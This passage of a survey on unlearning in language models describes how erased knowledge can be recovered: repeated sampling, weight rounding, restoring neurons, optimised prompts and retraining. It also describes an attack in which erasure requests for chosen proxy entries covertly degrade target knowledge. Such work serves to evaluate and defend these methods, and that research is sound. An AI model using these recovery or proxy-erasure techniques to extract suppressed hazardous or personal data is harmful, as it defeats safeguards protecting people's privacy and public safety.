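A developer who reported only the middle column would falsely reassure the councillor. Some replies are hard to explain unless the model still stored the answer. The NPO model, for example, reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the professions of one author's parents had shaped his style.

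The leak rates are probably too high, though. Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model that never learned about the two authors, and such a model would sometimes guess correctly. Their main example is a reply that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. The scoring was also unreliable, since a person who checked ten replies agreed with it on only seven. One reply scored as a leak said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

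Nearly plain questions produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5% of tests, about as often as most of the other questions, so the gap doesn't come only from clever questioning. Much of it must arise because forget quality compares probabilities, while the leak test examines written replies.

Translating the questions into seven languages produced far fewer leaks, about 3%. But the researchers measured leaks by word overlap. If they compared the replies with English reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would have scored close to zero. The studies surveyed by Qiu and colleagues, however, concluded that erasure in one language often does not carry over to others.

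A questioner can also try to recover an erased fact by asking about related facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) mapped related facts as a network and scored the model's confidence in each. They then had language models, calibrated against human judgements, try to infer the erased fact from what remained. They found that existing tests tend to overestimate erasure. However, such an inference is not necessarily a failure if the standard is a model retrained without the erased page, since that model might also work out the councillor's address from other pages. The result is therefore stronger evidence against claims to have removed a concept than against claims to have removed one page's influence.

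### Asking many times

A chatbot usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Most benchmarks record only the answer the model reaches by taking the most probable token at every step. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when somebody asks k times and keeps the most revealing answer:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

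where S_j scores how much answer j reveals. If every answer either leaks or does not, and each leaks with probability q, this equals 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The councillor's example shows why the measure needs a reference. A model retrained without her page gives her address 1% of the time, so the chance of it appearing at least once in 128 answers is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. That would count as a leak by this measure, although the model learned nothing from the page. A stranger would also have little reason to believe that one answer over the other 127.

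Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the retrained reference. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the table shows the average share of TOFU questions for which at least one of the model's answers implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
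| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

A model that never learned the answers would score 62.2%, so NPO's 74.5% makes its failure look more complete than it is. The original model scores 26.4 points above that baseline and NPO scores 12.3 points above it, which leaves 47% of the gap. Gradient difference leaves 81%, and both are still substantial failures.

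RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly searches for answers that leak, adds them to the forget set and trains again. They treat its very low score as a success, and somebody who only wants to prevent disclosure might agree. But removing the training influence would produce a higher score, because a model never trained on data about these authors would guess correctly far more often. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, also scores below the reference.

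An NPO model scored 26% on questions about biological hazards, about the same as guessing, however many times the researchers asked. When they added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. A test that counted only leaks would rate this model as excellent, even though it produced gibberish when it had to write its own answers.

### Compressing the weights and restoring neurons

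Developers often round a model's weights before release so that it needs less memory. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that this rounding can undo erasure. With erasure methods that also tried to preserve the model's other knowledge, models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% with each weight rounded to 4 bits.

Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values nearest to a weight of 0.42 are 0.4 and 0.5, and erasure changes the weight to 0.44. Both numbers round to 0.4, so the compressed model has the same weight as if nothing had been erased. Methods that protect a retain set tend to make such small changes. The councillor's address could therefore return in a compressed copy even though the full model passed every test, and anyone can compress an open model.

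Rounding cannot teach the model her address, since the person doing it need not know the address. The same applies to some of the evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap examined published models from which other researchers had tried to erase knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide that knowledge.

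*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026) reports that some altered models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on the standard multiple-choice test, where a model picks a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 altered models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before erasure.

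The methods hid the answers in two ways. Some made the model disrupt its own internal calculations whenever it processed text about cybersecurity. With others, including gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer appeared to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. These methods had strengthened a group of neurons (small units within a layer) that are active on every kind of text. In some of the models, returning a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

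Two other erasure methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's internal states in one common direction whenever it processed text about cybersecurity. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction that is the same for every question cannot store hundreds of separate answers, so most of them must have come from the altered weights. This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can fail a test on knowledge it still has.

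### Training the model again

Further training is usually the most effective way to recover erased knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), as summarized by Kaleem (2026) in *Compared to What?*, argues that erasure should be judged by whether training can reverse it, not by the model's output. The training data need not contain the erased facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model whose knowledge of hazardous biology had been targeted with the unlearning method RMU. The model answered 29.9% of the test questions correctly after unlearning, and 62.4% after further training on five examples from the retain set, which covers knowledge the model is meant to keep. It had answered 64.4% correctly before unlearning.

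In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used a stronger attack. They trained the altered model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first set. According to 新智元, accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before the erasure.

They also suggest that tests like TOFU, which use facts learned in recent fine-tuning, may make erasure look more robust than it is for facts learned in pre-training.

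As in the experiments on spurious forgetting, the models could no longer retrieve facts that their weights still encoded. A company that later adapts the model for legal work could therefore unintentionally restore the councillor's address.

### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues object that recovering erased knowledge does not by itself prove that erasure failed, because the recovery method may have supplied the answer, as when a pupil repeats what an examiner has just told them.

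Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a model that came out before TOFU and so could not have learned about the benchmark's fictional authors. They turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest improved significantly, so the questions evidently share patterns that help a model choose the right option. A model that had truly forgotten some of the authors could therefore appear to remember them after training on questions about the others.

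Prompts can carry answers too. Łucki and colleagues had used an automatic search to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an altered model's accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so storing that many right answers takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

while a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

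100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string is long enough, in principle, to contain all the answers the model got right. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used the trained model to find such a string. The string raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The calculation shows only that the string could hold the answers. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions in their search, and the answers to those amount to less than 20 bits. Any information about the other questions would have had to come from the models involved. This is possible, because the search used the original model, which knew many of the answers, as a guide.

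Results also depend on the form of the questions. With a string of this kind, an altered model chose the right multiple-choice answer 53.9% of the time but gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3%. In another comparison, RMU seemed to have removed knowledge more successfully than NPO when models had to write out answers, but the two looked much alike on multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several forms and limiting how much information a test can put into the model.

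Their objection applies most strongly to heavily optimised prompts and to retraining on TOFU. It applies much less to compression, repeated sampling or the removal of one internal direction, because none of these gives the model the missing facts. Deeb and Roger anticipated part of the objection by testing facts that did not follow from the ones they supplied. But the Phi-1.5 experiment shows that researchers can be wrong about which facts are independent, and the only way to check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

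### Models whose contents are known

Kaleem made that comparison in November 2026. He built the models so that he knew in advance what each contained. He invented 156 people and assigned each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities. Forty-eight were to be forgotten, 60 were to be retained, and 48 were never taught to any model. He used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, and a Qwen model with 596 million.

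For each, he made three kinds of reference model, which he calls anchors. The *present* anchor learned the birthplaces and kept them. The *absent* anchor was trained afresh without the 48 people to be forgotten. To make the *suppressed* anchor, Kaleem copied the present one and applied NPO to the copy, keeping its lower layers fixed. For any input, the suppressed anchor's internal states are identical to the present anchor's up to the last fixed layer, so the birthplaces are certainly still there, even though the model hardly ever outputs them.

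A test can show that knowledge has been removed only if it can distinguish the suppressed anchor from the absent one. Kaleem measured how well a test does this as the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in one model than in the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the two models.

Asking for the birthplaces failed. The suppressed and absent anchors were almost impossible to tell apart by their answers, whether the questions had the original wording (0.52 to 0.55) or a new one (0.51 to 0.58). Three tests of the models' internals passed:

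- A *linear probe* is a simple program trained to predict the city from the model's internal state. Kaleem never trained it on prompts about the person it was being scored on.
- The *logit lens* converts the internal state at a middle layer directly into a prediction, as if the model stopped there.
- The *relearning test* trains the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much better it gets at the other half.

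Kaleem answered the re-teaching objection in the relearning test by subtracting the improvement that came from training on people the model had never known, and by giving the absent anchor the same test. If training on some birthplaces helped a model guess others, the absent anchor would improve too.

He then applied the tests to real erasure methods, using the earliest point at which each model had forgotten enough without too much damage. The table compares each model with the absent anchor. The RMU figures are for Qwen only, because RMU never reached that point on GPT-2.

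| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

NPO and RMU appeared to have removed the birthplaces when tested with probes, but not when tested by relearning. Both tests had passed on the anchors, so a good result on only one test is not enough to show that a fact is gone. Kaleem's explanation is that these methods destroy the pattern a probe can read but leave the weights close enough to their old values for the model to relearn quickly.

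The last row shows a different problem. Nothing should make a person's true birthplace less likely than any other city in the absent anchor, but every altered model gave it a far lower probability than the absent anchor did. In one GPT-2 model altered with NPO, the average gap was 23.7 in natural log units, a factor of about 20 billion. About two-thirds of this gap was general damage, since the model also gave lower probabilities to the birthplaces of people it had never been trained on. The rest was specific to the people it was altered to forget.

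This test needs only the model's output probabilities, and it flagged every altered model. A low probability proves that the model differs from one that never learned the fact, but not that it still encodes the fact, because a method could destroy the fact and also push down the answer's probability. An attacker with a short list of possible addresses for the councillor might find the real one by looking for the address to which the model assigns a suspiciously low probability.

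A fourth internal test failed. It counted erasure as specific if the model's internal states moved at least 1.5 times as far for forgotten people as for people it had never learned about. On GPT-2, the test rejected a technique known to remove all the information a linear probe could use, and on Qwen it accepted a suppressed anchor.

Kaleem's experiment is better evidence for how to run these tests than for how well erasure works. The models are tiny by current standards, each fact is one word, and he had only one way of hiding facts to calibrate the tests. The relearning results are the least certain. He ran that test on a single absent anchor for each model, so nobody knows how much its score varies by chance, and the RMU model relearned faster than the present anchor, which had never lost the facts.

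His results also differ from Shone and Dunlap's on how NPO works. In his Qwen models, NPO weakened the correct answer in the middle layers as well as at the output, while in their larger models the answer seemed to survive until late in the calculation. The difference may arise because his models had only just learned the facts, and Deeb and Roger's warning suggests that such facts are easier to remove.

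### What a developer could honestly claim

No current test gives a developer enough evidence to tell the councillor that her address is no longer in the weights. Lizzo and Heck list guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved problems. The developer can say that the page had no influence on the model only if the model was retrained from scratch without it, and even then the model may have learned the address elsewhere.

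When a developer has only adjusted a model, the most defensible claim compares it with a similar model that never trained on the page. The developer could say that, over a stated number of answers to differently worded questions, a named version of the adjusted model gives her address no more often than the other model does. It could add that this remained true after compression and after further training that had the same effect on both models. The true address should also be about equally probable in both models, since a much lower probability in the adjusted model would show that the developer had suppressed the address.

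Few developers will have a second model of that kind for one person's request. They could instead add invented residents with invented addresses to the training data, erase some of them with the same method, and compare these with other invented residents who were left out of the training data. As with canaries, the result would support a general claim about the method on facts of a similar type and rarity, but not a claim about the councillor's own address.

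A developer that has only asked the model where she lives and received refusals can truthfully tell her that the model did not give her address in those tests. The developer should also tell her whether anyone outside the company can download the weights, because someone who retrains or compresses the model may get a different answer.

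## What else does a model lose when something is erased?

Trying to erase the councillor's address can leave traces of it in the weights and still make the model worse at questions about her office, her colleagues or seemingly unrelated topics. After a single request, scores on general tests often fall by only a few points. Scores on facts closely related to the target fall more, by 11 to 19 points in one recent experiment, and a long series of requests can ruin the model. Training on examples of what the model should keep, known as retain data, and making smaller changes to the weights both reduce the damage, though often partly because they erase less.

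### Why a fact is hard to separate from its neighbours

A model represents far more people, places and ideas than there are dimensions in any of its layers, so it has to use overlapping directions for them, which researchers call superposition. When an erasure method shifts the model's internal state for one person, it also shifts the states that overlap with that one. Ordinary further training has the same effect.

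Training tends to move a model's weights in similar directions for related facts, so erasing one fact tends to weaken the others. *UIPE* (2025) gives the example of a patient, John, who has diabetes and takes insulin. Lowering the probability of the diagnosis tends to lower the probability of the treatment too.

Losing the treatment may be welcome here, because anyone who knows about the insulin can guess the diagnosis. Wei and colleagues give the example of erasing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. A model can still infer this if it retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the term "deep unlearning" for erasure that also prevents such inferences.

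Deep unlearning does least harm when the developer removes a link that concerns only the target. If a model can infer the councillor's address from the fact that she lives opposite the library, the developer should remove that fact and keep the library's street, which other people need to know. Sometimes no such link exists. Wei and colleagues point out that a model could infer who runs a company from mentions of a person overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing decisions. Removing all those mentions would also remove much of what the model knows about the company.

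### How far does a request extend?

When the goal is to remove the influence of training data, a model retrained without that data shows what should be lost, but when the goal is to remove a concept, someone has to decide what the concept includes. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that forgetting one of TOFU's invented authors includes forgetting her birthplace, parents and works. With a real author, it is unclear whether the request also covers films based on her books. A model that keeps the films' plots keeps much of the novels, but removing them would also remove some of its information about the directors' and actors' careers.

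*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a model that should have forgotten about biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which could also serve as a weapon. Evaluators must decide whether the question belongs to the forgotten subject before they can mark the model's answer as a success or a failure.

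Requests to erase personal data are easier to limit if they name the kinds of fact to remove. If a councillor asks for her home address and telephone number to be removed, information about her public role is unaffected. A broader request such as "Forget me" might include the minutes of every meeting she chaired, which also record what other people did.

### Counting intended, collateral and incomplete forgetting

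Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model answers 1,000 questions correctly and the retrained reference would answer 950 of them. The model should therefore lose 50 correct answers after erasure. The altered model loses 35 of those 50, and also 35 of the 950 it should have kept.

| | Altered model still right | Altered model now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right (950) | 915 | 35 (collateral forgetting) |
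| Reference wrong (50) | 15 (incomplete forgetting) | 35 (intended forgetting) |

Accuracy falls by 7 points, from 100% to 93%. Half of the lost answers should have been kept, and 15 answers that should have been erased remain. The average shows neither problem, because a model that lost all 50 targets and 20 other answers would also score 93%, as would one that lost 70 answers it should have kept and none of the targets. Comparing the average with the reference model's 95% helps little, because the two models differ on 50 questions even though their scores are only 2 points apart.

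Even a separate score for the 950 questions can hide a concentrated loss. The 35 collateral losses are only 3.7% of those questions. But if 40 of the questions concern the councillor's colleagues, and 30 of the losses are among them, the model has lost three-quarters of its answers about those colleagues.

Developers of large models rarely have the reference needed for this count, because retraining is expensive. Hu and colleagues add that retraining may be impossible without the original training data or a way to trace the model's behaviour to particular documents.

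A single retrained model would not settle the matter either, because training runs differ. Suppose that 100 of the questions are borderline, and each retrained model answers a random half of them correctly. If a developer compares one retrained model with another, only the first will be right on about 25 questions, and only the second on about another 25. The developer would count the first group as collateral forgetting and the second as incomplete forgetting, even though the second model had forgotten exactly what it should. Averaging over many retrained models would remove this error but multiply the computation needed.

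Most experiments on language models therefore use the original model for comparison, so any loss outside the forget set counts as damage, even if a model retrained without the forget set would have the same loss.

### Damage near the target and far from it

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, could afford retrained references because they worked with small image classifiers. After they made a classifier forget the handwritten digit 9, its accuracy on other digits fell below the retrained model's. The gap was larger for digits whose internal representations were closer to those of a 9. For gradient ascent on a simple linear model, they proved that erasing example f adds an error on retained example q of roughly

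extra error ≈ c · (x_q · x_f)²

where x_q · x_f measures how much the two examples overlap and c is the same for every retained example. An example with three times the overlap suffers nine times the extra error.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found a similar pattern in language models. They built 100 forget sets, each with 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. Gradient ascent lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 9.3 points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 points on unrelated topics.

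The smallest of these falls may matter most, because unrelated topics include nearly everything the model knows. A 9.3-point fall on 100 questions means about 9 fewer correct answers, while a 2.9-point fall on 100,000 questions means 2,900 fewer. However, Su and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain set, which is the crudest method. NPO and one other method did much less damage, but they had much less effect on the passages to be forgotten. The damage varied between forget sets, and the researchers could predict much of it by comparing the text to be forgotten with the text to be kept.

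General benchmarks can miss such losses. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues took keywords from harmful text that models had been trained to forget and wrote harmless questions around them. For example, instructions for mixing a bomb's ingredients might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. In the worst case, an altered model gave incomplete or nonsensical answers to 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. In a second set, which extended to unrelated subjects, the figure reached 98.7%. But the researchers had trained a program to search for questions the altered model would fail to answer, so the 98.7% does not show how often an ordinary user would see such failures.

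A model may also fail to use knowledge it still has when forgotten material appears in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues paired questions about Harry Potter with questions about other fantasy novels, and did the same for other subjects. The table shows how much the model's answer to the question about unerased material, after erasure, overlapped in wording with the original model's answer.

| Forgotten subject | Method | Harmless question alone | Paired with a forgotten one |
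|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 31.1% | 14.2% |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 24.9% | 9.2% |
| Famous people | NPO | 19.1% | 5.3% |

These figures probably overstate the damage. A correct answer in different words scores lower on word overlap. The comparison also includes no overlap score for the original model on the paired questions, so part of the fall may come from answering two questions at once. One example is more persuasive. Asked only about Euler's theorem, an altered model gave a recognisable version of its earlier answer with nonsense symbols scattered through it. When the prompt also contained a question about norovirus, the reply contained nothing about the theorem.

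A single word could disrupt a model trained with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal states on forgotten material. Hu and colleagues took academic multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with a term from the forget set, such as the name of a viral enzyme in an algebra question. The right answers had not changed, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The gradient ascent and NPO models were almost unaffected, perhaps because they had learned to assign those terms low probability and so rejected them easily.

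### Erasing one thing to damage another

Superposition can also link things that seem unrelated. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed how someone could exploit this. For each target they wanted to damage, they searched up to 100,000 Wikidata entries for "proxies", which produced internal states in the model that closely matched the target's in at least one layer. They then had the model forget only the proxies, and used another model to score its answers from 0 to 1.

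| Entries erased | Average fall for the targets | Average fall for unrelated entries |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen proxies | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number of random entries | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The worst damage was to knowledge about demographic groups, where a Llama model's score fell from 0.850 to 0.281. Most proxies shared almost no wording with their targets, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect the requests. The attack also worked without access to the attacked model's weights, because the researchers could choose proxies using another model from the same family.

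The random requests are a better guide to ordinary erasure, and their results suggest that it does little damage to most unrelated knowledge. But the researchers matched the two kinds of request only by size. If the model forgot less of the random entries than of the chosen ones, that would explain part of the difference in damage.

### Erasing across text and images

Some models accept images as well as text, so users can ask about the same fact in another way. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models forget 250 real entities, including people, landmarks and films. They also tested 500 related entities that the models were meant to remember. The table shows accuracy for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights after training on text alone. In the last two columns, a picture replaced the entity's name in the question.

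| Method | Targets, by name | Related entities, by name | Targets, by picture | Related entities, by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 80.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 63.2% | 74.2% | 63.8% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 70.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.9% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 72.9% |

When the questions used names, accuracy always fell more on the targets than on the related entities. When they used pictures, it fell about as much on the related entities as on the targets, or more. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on the targets and 17.0 on the related entities. Most of the intended forgetting did not carry over from text to pictures, but almost all of the unintended forgetting did. Training on text and pictures together made the model forget more of the targets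 when the questions used pictures.

### Many requests in sequence

People will send their requests at different times, so the losses can compound. If each request reduced a model's performance by 3%, 20 requests would leave it with 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its original performance. Ren and colleagues report that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that erasing several sets of material from one model in sequence damages it more than erasing each set from a separate copy of the model, even when the amount forgotten is similar. Earlier erasures may already have weakened part of what a later one targets, so applying the later one at full strength changes the model more than necessary.

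In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), Belieni, Erthal and colleagues made five requests in a row, each to forget two fictional authors from the TOFU dataset. The table shows a combined score for other knowledge in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The score was 0.667 before the first request.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | After 5, with projection |
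|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.380 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| Refusal training | 0.634 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.477 |

Projection is their remedy. After each request, they record the main directions, V, of the inputs that the forgotten text produces at each layer. When a later request calls for a weight change G, they apply

G′ = G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For any input x that lies within the recorded directions, G′x = 0, so the new change does not alter that layer's response to it. Later requests should then neither revive earlier material nor damage it further.

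Projection can make erasure less complete. With gradient ascent, the model's answers about authors it was meant to forget still had an overlap of 0.38 with the reference answers, compared with 0.07 without projection and 0.93 before erasure. Each request also uses up directions. At the researchers' limit of 256 per request, a layer with 3,072 input dimensions could run out after 12 requests. The researchers ran each test only once, on small models.

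*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 erasure requests in sequence. After gradient ascent, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 24.4% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. The paper's own method, FIT, skips repeated material, chooses a gentler method for requests that could do more harm, and changes only a quarter of the layers. It kept the MMLU score at 65.6%, against 66.0% for a stand-in reference model fine-tuned on only the material to keep. On that material, however, the FIT model's combined score differed from the reference's by 29%, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed.

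A developer could avoid the damage from repeated erasures by returning to the original model each time and erasing everything requested so far in one operation, but it would have to keep a copy of all the data people had asked it to delete. The approach in *ICCU* reduces the number of erasures by collecting requests and processing them in periodic rounds, but the GDPR's usual one-month deadline would still require about twelve rounds a year.

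### What the model writes instead

A model that has lost an answer may make one up. After Liu and colleagues tried to erase facts about Taylor Swift, who was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania, altered models gave her birthplace as Lancaster, Canada or South America. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models invented answers about things nobody had asked to erase. One described "Women" as a thriller film. Another agreed to present Nintendo as a supplier of medical technology, which the original model had refused to do. Most of these answers were fluent, so a user who didn't know the subject could easily believe them.

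Invented answers about the erased target do not always mean that erasure has failed, because a model retrained without the target data might also produce them. Hu and colleagues add that a standard reply such as "I don't know" might reveal the erasure.

Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. In Belieni and colleagues' test, refusal training had reduced the score for other knowledge almost to zero by the third erasure request, most likely because the model refused nearly everything. The effect was milder when they made the model forget real people it knew from pre-training, with the score falling from 0.702 after the first request to 0.559 after the fifth. A model may also learn to refuse a particular style of answer. To check for this, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds harmless tasks around innocuous features of forgotten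 answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B".

People who share a name with someone whose data is erased are at particular risk. Suppose a baker and a surgeon are both called Maria Rossi, and the baker has her data erased. If a question begins with the name, the model's internal state at that point is the same whichever woman the user means. Only later words, such as "the surgeon", can tell them apart. A method that disrupts the state at the name may therefore make the model refuse to discuss the surgeon, or make it invent a career for her. Including pages about the surgeon in the retain set could prevent this, but the developer has to know that she exists, and hundreds of people may share a common name.

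### Do retain data and local edits solve the problem?

Developers of erasure methods can reply that much of this damage comes from crude methods. In Xu and colleagues' test of 300 requests, adding ordinary training on retained text to gradient ascent raised the final MMLU score from 24.4% to 62.2%. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on that text left the score at 24.5%.

Retain data mainly protects what it contains. Dolgova and Stich proved in a simplified model that training on the whole retain set can restore agreement with the retrained reference on that set, but not on new examples that overlap with the forget set. When Ko and colleagues added the failures they had found to the retain set and repeated the erasure, new failures appeared elsewhere.

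Repair can also partly undo the erasure. Li and colleagues developed a method that restores damaged targets while trying to keep the proxies suppressed. In a Llama model tested on general facts, erasure with NPO had lowered the proxies' score from 0.830 to 0.294. The repair raised it to 0.585, recovering more than half of the loss. In most of their other tests, the proxies recovered much less.

Local edits involve a similar trade-off. When Liu and colleagues applied NPO through LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, accuracy on related entities fell by 8.5 points instead of 14.9. But accuracy on the targets also fell less, by 23.1 points instead of 35.3. Related entities therefore lost 0.37 points for each point of intended forgetting, only slightly less than the 0.42 lost without LoRA. With LoRA, most scores on ten general benchmarks barely changed, though gradient ascent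 lowered one science score from 74.3% to 68.5%.

In Xu and colleagues' test of PISCES, which edits the weights linked to a particular concept, the model scored only 25.6% on MMLU after 300 requests. The test may be unfair to a method designed to remove one concept at a time, but it shows that a narrow edit is not necessarily safe to repeat.

Another approach is to push the model's internal states for forgotten and retained text further apart. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), this cut the loss of retained knowledge over four erasure requests from 37.1% to 3.0%. But forgetting became weaker with each request, and the overall scores of the two versions were close, at 0.489 and 0.460.

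The evidence for the reply is therefore strongest for general abilities after a single request, and much weaker for facts close to the target. A developer who erases the councillor's address should test, before and after, what the model knows about her office, her colleagues and anyone known to share her name. Unless the developer can compare the results with those of a model retrained without the address, they cannot tell which losses are collateral, but the tests can still detect damage that a general benchmark would miss.

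## Can the same aims be met without erasing anything from the weights?

A developer that cannot prove it has erased the councillor's address has other ways to keep it from strangers. It can remove the address from the training text before training, or limit how much the model learns from any one page. After training, it can block the address in the chatbot's answers and leave the page out of the next model's training text. It can also keep personal details in a database outside the model. If only the developer runs the model, filtering its answers carefully and cleaning the next model's training text will usually give the councillor most of what she wants. If anyone can download the weights, the only lasting protection comes from steps the developer took before or during training.

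### Removing personal data before training

OpenAI (2025) describes leaving out websites that mainly collect personal data, removing duplicate text, and masking personal details in what remains. In 2026, it released a version of its masking tool, Privacy Filter, for anyone to use. The tool is a small language model that labels private details such as addresses and phone numbers. Because it uses context, it could in principle keep the councillor's name and office but mask her street, without her having to ask or even know that the page exists.

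On a standard test, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. If a training text contained 100 million private details, a 2% miss rate would leave two million of them. OpenAI warns that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers, may work less well in some languages, and does not make text anonymous.

Automated filtering can leave a lot of personal data in a dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a published collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its creators had used a program to find and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. They also found credit card and passport numbers. A better detector would have helped only somewhat, since the commercial one the creators tested still missed about 6% of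 faces.

Opting out afterwards is a weak remedy, because people have to discover that they are in the collection and then find their entry. When someone found their medical records in an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, one of its developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Removing an entry from the original collection also doesn't delete it from existing copies, and users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

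Removing duplicates makes memorisation less likely, but software that looks for copied pages would keep a newspaper article that gives the councillor's address in different words. In the experiments of *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, researchers extracted some email addresses even though each had appeared only once in the fine-tuning text. The models began to give 177 of these addresses only after later training on other text. When the researchers repeated that later stage without the text that contained matching names, the models no longer gave 167 of the 177. A developer therefore has to clean the text for every stage of training.

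### Does knowledge stay out if a model never learned it?

The best evidence on this comes from work on hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then kept some of the harmless flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

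The researchers compared these models with ones that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal states on unwanted subjects. At first the two approaches worked about equally well, with little effect on other abilities. When the researchers then trained the models on the unwanted material, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the others. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon restored the knowledge in the circuit-broken models, but it had no such effect on the filtered ones.

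The Wikipedia result is more relevant to the councillor, because a company could adapt a filtered model to legal work without restoring her address. Deliberate retraining is a smaller threat to her than in the biology case, because anyone who wanted to train her address back into the model would already need to have it.

Other experiments found the same advantage, but its size varied. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model altered with RMU regained the unwanted knowledge within 50 training steps, while a strictly filtered model took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, in models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the removal of whole documents took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much. This gap widened as models grew. *DETER* (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained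 against some of them during pre-training, which made the subject even harder to teach later.

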